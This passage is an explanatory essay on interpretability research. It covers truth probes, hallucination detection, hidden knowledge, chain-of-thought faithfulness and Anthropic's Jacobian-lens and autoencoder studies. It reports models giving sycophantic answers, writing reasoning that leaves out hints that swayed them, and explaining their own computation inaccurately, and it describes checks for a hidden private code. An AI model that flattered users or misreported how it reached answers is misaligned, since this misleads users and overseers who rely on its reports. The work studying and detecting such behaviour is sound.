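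Li and colleagues looked at attention only on ordinary strings. In some models, an attention head distinguished the positions where more brackets had closed than opened, which a model would need to detect to check nesting. Models with such a head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings. The researchers then made all the attention uniform, which removed the pattern. For one type of head, this made models worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected. For the other type, which was much more common, it made them better, so the presence of those heads predicted that a model would apply the rule even though their attention pattern made it less likely to do so.

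So an explanation can predict behaviour without describing its cause, and meeting a higher one of the four standards doesn't guarantee meeting the lower ones. A prediction may be all that a user needs, but an engineer who tried to improve these models by strengthening the wrong heads would have done harm.

The experiment also shows why good performance on familiar input isn't enough. Some one-layer models judged the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. They couldn't have used this rule for ordinary strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the unfamiliar ones. A researcher who tested only ordinary strings would have concluded that attention hardly mattered.

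These were toy models with known rules, and nobody can train hundreds of copies of a frontier model to look for such correlations. But there are some signs that the approach can work on language models. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study of a counting task in which Gurnee and colleagues used attention patterns to predict a specific way the model would fail, then built an input that confirmed the prediction.

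### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even if an explanation passes a test, a different one might pass it too. Statisticians call a problem identifiable if the evidence can single out one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how this can fail in a network with one input $X$, which is 0 or 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

A common way to test a proposed circuit is to delete everything else in the network and see whether the output stays the same. But more than one circuit can pass this test. Suppose a network copies its input to two components, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Deleting either component leaves the output unchanged, so whichever one remains looks like the whole mechanism. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple.

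A better intervention can distinguish between these explanations. If the researcher sets $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the real network outputs 1, but someone who thought $B$ was the whole mechanism would have predicted 0. Only the explanation that includes both $A$ and $B$ passes both this test and the same test on $B$. In a large network, though, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations.

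In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted the candidate explanations of a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in many ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or check separately for each of the two cases where the inputs differ.

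The researchers found 85 circuits in one tiny network that each gave the right answer every time on their own. They could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also worked in reverse, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that behaved like its steps when they swapped activations between runs. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

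The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models do an enormous number of tasks, so there is some reason to hope that they have fewer competing explanations than these toy networks. But language models have redundancy too. Hochman and colleagues found alternative routes for most facts.

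Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that a model can have more than one explanation. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions, and physicists don't consider this a problem. For someone deciding whether to believe a model's answer, I think it matters whether the rival explanations make the same predictions for every input.

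In the network with $A$ and $B$, both circuits give the right output for every possible input, so a user doesn't need to know which is correct. "Doctor" and "male" also fit the data equally well, but they imply different translations when the sentence is about a woman.

### What an explanation must do to support trust

Explanations in most sciences are partial and approximate, and interpretability researchers admit that their methods need conceptual and practical improvement. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends the field against people who think it can't succeed. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still study, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He also lists practical benefits. For example, the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads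 that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of language model.

Potts is much less positive about interpretability's role in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the post-training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or feature to find or fix the problem. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the longer term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

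This suggests that an explanation can support trust in an answer only if researchers can use it to predict, before they see the results, how the model will do on questions of that kind, including when it will be wrong. These predictions should be better than those from the same method applied to a random network. They should also be better than predictions based only on the model's past answers, since otherwise the user could rely on that record and ignore the explanation. The explanation needn't be complete or unique, as long as any rival explanations that fit the evidence agree about the question at hand.

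Interventions remain valuable because a prediction based on a cause is more likely to be right in new conditions. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which features with a causal role predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs better than features without one. But a successful intervention on one prompt doesn't show whether the model's answers to other prompts are correct. Anthropic's swap of Texas for California was good evidence that Claude used the state to find the capital, but not that Claude would give the right capital for a less familiar place.

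## Can researchers tell from a model's internal state whether its answer is true?

If a signal in a model's activations reliably differed between true and false answers, people could use it to decide whether to believe an answer, even if nobody could fully explain how the model computed the answer or the signal. Since 2022 researchers have repeatedly found signals that seem to differ in this way, but they disagree about what the signals track.

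A detector that seems to pick out true statements from a model's activations could be tracking any of four things: whether the statement is true, whether the model represents it as true, whether the model recognises the subject, or whether people would say it. For easy trivia, all four usually hold. "Paris is in France" is true, people often write it, and a model has plenty of information about Paris, so a detector that tracked any one of these would seem to detect truth. "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" is false, although its subject is famous. "People use only a tenth of their brains" is also false and people often say it, but a model trained on enough debunkings might represent it as false. If all the training text repeated the same mistake, the model would probably represent the mistake as true, and its activations would not reveal the right answer.

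### How a truth probe works

A truth probe tries to read from a model's activations whether a statement is true. To train one, a researcher collects statements labelled true or false, runs each through the model and saves the vector at the final full stop in one layer, where attention can have gathered information from the whole sentence. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used a linear probe, which computes

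$$p(\text{true}\mid h)=\sigma\big(w\cdot(h-\mu)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the saved vector, $\mu$ is the average vector over the training statements, and $w$ is a list of weights (4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B). Training changes only $w$, not the language model. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, so 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. Researchers call $w$ a truth direction because the further a statement's vector lies along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true.

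Researchers usually score probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always gets the order backwards scores 0.

Early results were encouraging. Burns and colleagues (2022) found a truth direction without using any labels, by looking for one that assigned opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network on labelled statements, and it separated true from false better than the model's output probabilities did. Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported that a linear probe was enough to separate them, and that its direction also worked on other topics and sentence structures.

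In 2024 Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements. Poulis and colleagues show how this can happen. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 they scored close to 0 on negated statements, classifying "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. They may have been detecting whether the two places are associated, which is closer to what people would say than to what is true. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement.

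The probes also became less reliable when the model had to work something out. One test statement is that exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany. Each city's location is easy to recall, but the model also has to count. For statements like this and for arithmetic, a truth direction appeared only in later layers. Poulis and colleagues found that probes transferred much less well when the truth depended on a few such steps.

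### Falsehoods unlike the training examples

A detector would be most useful for errors that nobody had collected examples of. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with one kind of statement and tested them on others. The probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction. But this means a probe trained on facts about the real world tends to classify "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, so it isn't simply detecting truth about the world.

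The same probes almost completely failed on sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions with no context. They then asked again, adding a biography of a user who had relevant expertise and believed a particular answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of statement scored about 0.55 at distinguishing cases where the model switched to the user's answer from cases where it kept its original one.

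The probes scored about the same in a second test, where the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers counted a true statement as the lie. With the labels reversed, a probe that tracked literal truth should have scored near 0, and one that tracked what the user expected should have scored near 1. The actual score, 0.55, was not close to either.

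A probe trained on all the kinds of statement and lie together did well on all of them. So the activations contain a general direction, but researchers need examples of sycophancy to find one that covers it. Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly how well a probe would transfer by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on the new material. But this comparison requires labelled examples of the new material, so it doesn't help with a new kind of falsehood. Post-training seems to make the problem worse. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophancy in both the 70B and 8B Llama models before post-training, but only 0.62 and 0.59 afterwards.

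Results on ordinary hallucinations are mixed as well. *PARALLAX* (2026) compared seven methods of detecting them from activations, and five were close to chance on every dataset. The other two, Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 method and the newer DRIFT, averaged about 0.88 across twelve models on a test called HaluBench, where DRIFT did no better than the older method. DRIFT scored only 0.73 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions. The score may be lower there because the signal partly tracks what people say, although the two tests differ in other ways too.

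### Recall or truth?

Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) that these signals mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject. They distinguish two kinds of hallucination. In an unassociated hallucination, the model has no information about the subject and gives an answer that has little to do with the name, such as completing "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". An associated hallucination comes from a real association. For example, a model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the training text often mentions the two together. In their example, the same association gives the right answer when the prompt asks where Obama studied.

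Cheang and colleagues gave 12,293 prompts made from Wikidata, a public database of facts, to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

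They then disrupted the vectors at the name and at the end of the prompt, one layer at a time. Correct answers and associated hallucinations depended on the same positions and layers, following the usual stages of factual recall. Unassociated hallucinations depended much less on the name. At layer 25 of Llama, the final vectors for unassociated hallucinations still resembled one another, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. The vectors for correct answers and associated hallucinations had spread out, with an average similarity of about 0.2, and the two groups largely overlapped.

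Next they tested five signals on separating correct answers from each kind of hallucination, training a probe for the three that come from inside the model. The scores are AUROC:

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
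| Vector at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

In Llama, monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page (last row) detected unassociated hallucinations nearly as well as the probes did, even though they require no access to the model. A probe that scores 0.9 on obscure subjects may therefore be measuring little more than how well known the subject is.

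Training the models to refuse ran into the same difficulty. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. It declined only 28% of questions that led to associated hallucinations, about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had previously answered correctly. Training directly on associated hallucinations raised its refusal rate on them to only 33%.

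The subtitle's claim that internal states mainly reflect recall "rather than truthfulness" is slightly too strong. A score of 0.69 is poor but clearly better than chance, so the last vector seems to contain some information about correctness. The sorting method also guarantees part of the similarity, since it counts a hallucination as associated only if it relies on the name more than an average correct answer does. The experiments on the vectors are better evidence because the sorting didn't use them. These results all come from short factual prompts on two small models.

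Associated hallucinations were also the minority, at 16% of Llama's errors. Even for the most popular subjects, 34% of all answers were unassociated hallucinations and 14% were associated, so most errors were of the kind that probes can detect. The remaining errors are hard for users and detectors to spot because they concern familiar subjects and the model gives them a high probability. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting scores for the two kinds separately and adding an outside check, such as a search for the fact.

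### When recognising a name turns off "I don't know"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the source of the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that depends on recognition in much the same way. They asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it answered that it couldn't find a record of such a sports figure. When they gave it the same question as plain text to continue, rather than in a conversation, it made up the answer "pickleball".

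In the attribution graph, the conversation format activates a group of "can't answer" features whatever the question, so this model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, those for Jordan activate features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group.

To test this, Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, and Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening the same features on the Jordan question sometimes made it respond with words like "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question wasn't enough to make Claude decline. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and the researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

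A model can recognise a person without knowing the requested fact about them. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined to name one. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active on the Karpathy question, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined that question too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such cases as misfires, in which a familiar name turns off the model's default of declining and the model then produces a plausible answer.

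The Karpathy answer looks like an associated hallucination, although nobody ran Cheang and colleagues' test on it. If training teaches a model to decline when it doesn't recognise the subject, that training won't help with famous subjects, which would also explain their result on refusals. Active "known answer" features therefore show that Claude has recognised something in the question, which is useful but weak evidence that the answer is right.

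### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

There is also evidence that activations contain more than recognition. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models hold facts that they don't express. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$ and a scoring method $S$, the measure is

$$K_q=\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

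where $\Omega$ contains every pair of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$, and the bracket counts 1 if the right one scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a higher average $K$ than any score based on its output probabilities.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. There were two acceptable answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one acceptable and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012, and in 1,000 tries it never produced "Volvo Buses". Ranking the answers by these probabilities got three of the eight pairs right, so $K$ is 0.375. The researchers also showed the model each answer and asked whether it was correct. Ranking by the probability of "True" got five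 pairs right, and a linear probe on the activations got all eight.

Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe beat every output-based score in all three models. Its advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 tries. Some of these cases may be luck, since a random ranking of six candidates would put the right answer first a sixth of the time, but luck can't explain the consistent advantage across models and types of question.

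This result seems to conflict with Cheang and colleagues' because the two groups tested their probes on different tasks. Gekhman and colleagues compared several answers to one question. The model recognises "Volvo B58" equally well whichever answer follows, so recognition alone can't explain why the probe scores Volvo Buses above BMW. Cheang and colleagues compared answers to different questions, where recognition varies widely and can hide a weaker signal of correctness. A user's situation is normally closer to Cheang and colleagues' test, since the user has one answer and no alternatives to compare it with.

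Hidden knowledge has also been hard to use. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest out of 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the samples, but the model often didn't produce it.

Researchers have had limited success in correcting a model's answers by pushing its activations along a truth direction. Ying and colleagues found that, in a small Llama model, pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the right answer over a decoy by about 5% on average, while pushing along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The interventions mostly strengthened answers that the model already favoured. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) likewise reports that its probes could detect hallucinations but that steering the activations failed to correct them. The model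 may not use the signal that a probe reads, or may use it only in combination with others.

### Yellow bananas and belief

We expect someone who believes that bananas are yellow to say "yellow" when asked what colour they are, and to agree when told that they are yellow. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku judges whether such a claim is true. They asked it to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow, and then to whether it is red. They expected the model to retrieve "yellow" and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did.

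Instead, one set of attention heads ("concordance heads") responded when the colour fitted the banana, and another set ("discordance heads") responded when it didn't. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the input to these heads changed Claude's answer from yes to no. The same heads helped to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, apparently by recognising that 18 and 23 are five apart, without computing the sum. Kamath and colleagues tentatively conclude that the model uses different mechanisms to produce an answer and to check one.

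The experiments don't establish that the two mechanisms are unconnected, as The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* states. They cover a few prompts, and Kamath and colleagues don't yet know how many kinds of property these heads can check, or exactly what information the heads use to reach a verdict. The article also quotes Josh Batson's comparison, in MIT Technology Review, of a model to a book that praises pizza on one page and pasta on another. Batson's point is that nobody asks what the book really thinks, because it is a book.

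The comparison with a book is a good warning against assuming that a model is consistent, but a book has nothing like heads that check both claims about fruit and sums. People can also recognise a word that they can't recall, and we don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs about what it means. The banana result still allows us to say that a model "believes" something, provided that we specify which ability we mean. On the Volvo question, there is no single answer to what Gemma believed about the bus, because it gave a 0.98 probability of being correct to both "Volvo Buses", which it never produced as an answer, and "BMW Group".

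This matters for truth probes because many of them are trained on statements the model reads rather than answers it produces. Such a probe may detect the result of the model's check on a statement, which can differ from the answer the model would give. It also matters when users ask a model whether its last answer was correct, as they commonly do. A "yes" can add some information because it may come from partly different mechanisms, but those mechanisms were learned from the same training text and can produce the same mistake.

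## Can a model say how it reached its answer?

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. When asked how it got there, it describes adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens, as children learn to do at school. Researchers at Anthropic traced the sum with an attribution graph, as they did for the question about Dallas, and found a different method. As Anthropic describes it, the model works along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the sum from something near 36 and something near 60, and arrives at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

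The mismatch makes sense because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. In pretraining, any computation that gets from "36 + 59 =" to 95 will do, and no text shows a network which one to use. The model learned to explain addition from text written by people, who described carrying the 1 because that's what they do on paper. Post-training is unlikely to correct the explanation, because human raters can't see the model's computation and would probably prefer the schoolbook method to a true account of how the model estimates the sum's rough size and works out its last digit on separate paths.

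Claude's explanation describes a sound method for adding 36 and 59, but Claude used a different one. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls written reasoning faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on, and treats the validity of the steps as a separate matter.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude explained the sum only after answering. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write out their reasoning before answering. This text, called a chain of thought, can affect the answer, but it may leave out something else that affected it.

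In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switches to A when given the hint, the hint very probably made the difference, and faithful reasoning should include it. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in only 25% of such cases, and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

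A more recent paper, *Lie to Me* (2026), gives R1 a score of 74.8% on the same kind of test, nearly double the earlier figure. These scores depend on which questions and hints the researchers choose, and on what they count as mentioning a hint. *Lie to Me* notes that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model. Users therefore can't infer from either figure how often R1's reasoning leaves something out in ordinary use.

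Reasoning models do seem to be better at reporting what influenced their answers than models without reasoning training. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they significantly more often mentioned the cues that swayed them, and suggested that rewarding models by fixed rules might encourage faithfulness. But such rules don't directly reward faithfulness. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, with rewards for the right answer and the right format, whatever the reasoning contained. This favours text that helps the model reach the right answer, even if the text isn't a valid derivation or a reader would misinterpret it.

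Asking the model about its reasoning afterwards runs into the same problem as the sum. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested whether models acknowledged an influence that was present in their written reasoning, and they generally didn't. A reader who has the chain of thought is better off examining it than asking the model to explain it.

### When the model needs to write things down

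A model can easily use a hint such as "the professor thinks it's A" while it processes the question, without writing anything about it. But when a hard problem needs more consecutive steps than the model's layers can do, the calculation has to continue through the text. If the model writes down an intermediate result and then depends on it, the written result is part of how it reached the answer.

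*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a review of the debate, cites 2025 reports by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do well. It also cites a 2026 finding by Boppana and colleagues that models often go on reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A model therefore probably uses its written reasoning to solve a difficult integral, but not to name the capital of France. Researchers can test whether a step matters by changing it. If the final answer reliably changes too, the step probably contributed to it.

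This is a good reply to the hint experiments, but the reasoning a model needs to write out can still be incomplete. A model could work through a chemistry problem in writing, depend on every line, and still choose between two close options because of the professor's hint. The working would show how it reached the two options but not why it chose one of them.

### The words a model is ready to say

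In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which investigates which of a model's internal contents it can put into words. They use a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words the model would become more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text, if a given vector in the residual stream were slightly stronger.

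A Jacobian is a table of slopes that describes how a small change in one vector changes another. Gurnee and colleagues calculated these slopes for 1,000 prompts and averaged them:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into token scores, as the model does at its last layer, gives a ranked list of words. The slopes for a single prompt also reflect how the model uses a concept in that prompt, such as turning "spider" into "8" when the question is about legs. Averaging over many prompts removes most of this effect and leaves the model's general tendency to output "spider".

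The lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. The researchers call the combinations of a small number of these directions the J-space. In the middle layers, about 25 of the directions are typically active at once, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the vectors' components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, changing nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the unstated middle step produced the answer that matched the new step 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

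The model does seem to have used the animal to find the number, because swaps of the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. Exchanging spiders for ants could also have changed the answer directly, if the "spider" direction overlapped with the direction for "8", but then both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

The model can also use the same representation to answer several questions. When the researchers swapped the representation of "France" for that of "China", Claude changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent to match. This worked less reliably in a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, where 76 of 192 swaps put the expected answer first. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, perhaps because the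 model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens has the wrong directions for them.

### Reporting a thought and using it

Some of what a model reports about itself is accurate. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, then added the "lightning" direction to them while Claude was reading the question. Claude reported lightning, and the experiment worked for most of the concepts they tried.

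The researchers also asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. To see where its answer came from, they split the representation of each concept into a J-space part, which accounted for 6% to 7% of the variation, and the rest. When they replaced the J-space part with that of another concept, the new concept was among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest, even though they had scaled both changes to the same size.

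A model can also use information without going through the part that supports its reports. The researchers gave Claude passages in one language and swapped the direction for that language with another. With a Spanish passage and a swap to French, they got these results:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
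| Give the word for "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence inserted into the passage | Yes | Yes |

So Claude could say that a passage was in French and still continue it in Spanish. Something similar happened with line lengths. When Claude continued a text with regular line breaks, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and Claude answered 46. When they swapped the forties for the sixties, Claude answered 65 but still broke its lines in the same places. The number Claude reports evidently isn't what controls its line breaks.

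### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every position, across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words that the model was already likely to output next, so that the removal would disrupt its internal reasoning and not just its output. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Scores for judging sentiment and grammar, finding answers in a passage and answering multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed.

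Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, goes too far in concluding that the J-space isn't involved in recalling simple facts. With its J-space removed, Sonnet 4.5 did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 on TriviaQA, a quiz without answer options. The removal impaired its ability to pick a fact from a list much less than its ability to produce one. Kamath and colleagues' experiment with bananas had also suggested that Claude uses different mechanisms to produce an answer and to check one.

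The removal also somewhat supports the view that models rely on written reasoning when they need it. Claude's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered at once. Gurnee and colleagues think the model had written down what it would otherwise have had to hold in the J-space.

### Asking a model how it knows

Nobody in the study asked Claude how it knew a fact, so any conclusion about this from the results is an inference. Suppose a user asks a model for Angela Merkel's mother tongue, gets "German", and then asks how it knows. To report this accurately, the model would need access to the process that retrieved "German", or to some record of where the fact came from. The Jacobian lens shows words that the model is ready to say, such as "German" or "Germany", but it hasn't revealed a record of the weights that supplied them or the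 documents that shaped those weights.

The retrieval may also happen too early for the model to report. In Claude, the lens gives meaningful words only from a little over a third of the way through the network. In Llama and Qwen, Hochman and colleagues found facts available earlier, within the first quarter of the layers on average. These are different models, and the lens may be poor at reading early layers. But if Claude is similar, it usually retrieves the fact before the layers whose contents it can report.

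A reply such as "I learned this from biographies of Merkel" is then probably a guess about where such facts usually come from, much as the schoolbook method was a guess about how people usually add. The guess may be right, and a user can look up any source the model names. But the reply itself isn't independent evidence for the answer, because the model would probably give the same kind of reply if the answer were wrong.

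A model seems more likely to be able to report the intermediate results of a multi-step answer. For example, Claude can report "spider" if someone asks which animal it used to reach the answer 8. The lens also showed 21, then 42, then 49 when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps. It didn't show how the model added 4 and 17, which is the kind of step that Claude 3.5 Haiku described wrongly.

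### What outside experts thought

Anthropic invited several experts to comment on the study and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of them, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the theory that inspired the study. In this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace in the brain that many other processes can use. They point out that people also invent explanations of their own thinking. In experiments on choice blindness, for example, the experimenter secretly swaps the photograph a person picked for one they rejected, and the person then explains why they picked it. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that models have a similar limitation and cite the addition example, but they think it hasn't been documented well enough yet.

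Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that some of Claude's representations are special in the way the study describes. They are less sure that these form one connected system. They also stress that the lens has directions only for single tokens, so it can miss a concept such as "sheepdog" that may take several. This weakens any argument based on what the lens doesn't show, including the inference about Merkel.

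Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced the results on translation but not those on poetry and arithmetic. Nanda thinks the failures could be due to their own mistakes or to Qwen being a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. So it remains possible for Qwen, unlike for Claude, that swapping in "France" works partly because the pattern for "France" contains some of the pattern for "Paris". Nanda is nonetheless convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory. He expects the lens to miss things and produce false positives, and thinks it will be more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

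### Translating activations into sentences

The Jacobian lens produces only lists of words. Two months earlier, another Anthropic team had published a method that produces whole paragraphs: Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained copies of a model to describe its activations. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. With $h$ for the original vector and $z$ for the description, training reduces the average error

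$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}$ is the reconstructor. Nobody knows the correct description of a vector, so the researchers reward descriptions that let the reconstructor recover it.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never seen such a vector in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text, after which the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance. Further training raised this to between 60% and 80% in the three Claude models they studied.

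The researchers also checked whether the descriptions were accurate, using five tests in which they could tell what information a vector should contain. Scores improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. Claude Opus 4.6's score on one classification test rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that simply read the original text would do well on all five tests, so although they show that the descriptions contain real information, they don't show that the method finds anything that reading the text would miss.

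The two copies might also have developed a private code, using meaningless text that happened to help the reconstructor. To check this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

In another test, the researchers edited a description to see whether the model's behaviour would change. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about someone who grabs a carrot, and the description at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt a vector from each version and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. About half the time, the model's new line ended with "mouse" or "house", though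 some of the results were garbled.

### Made-up details

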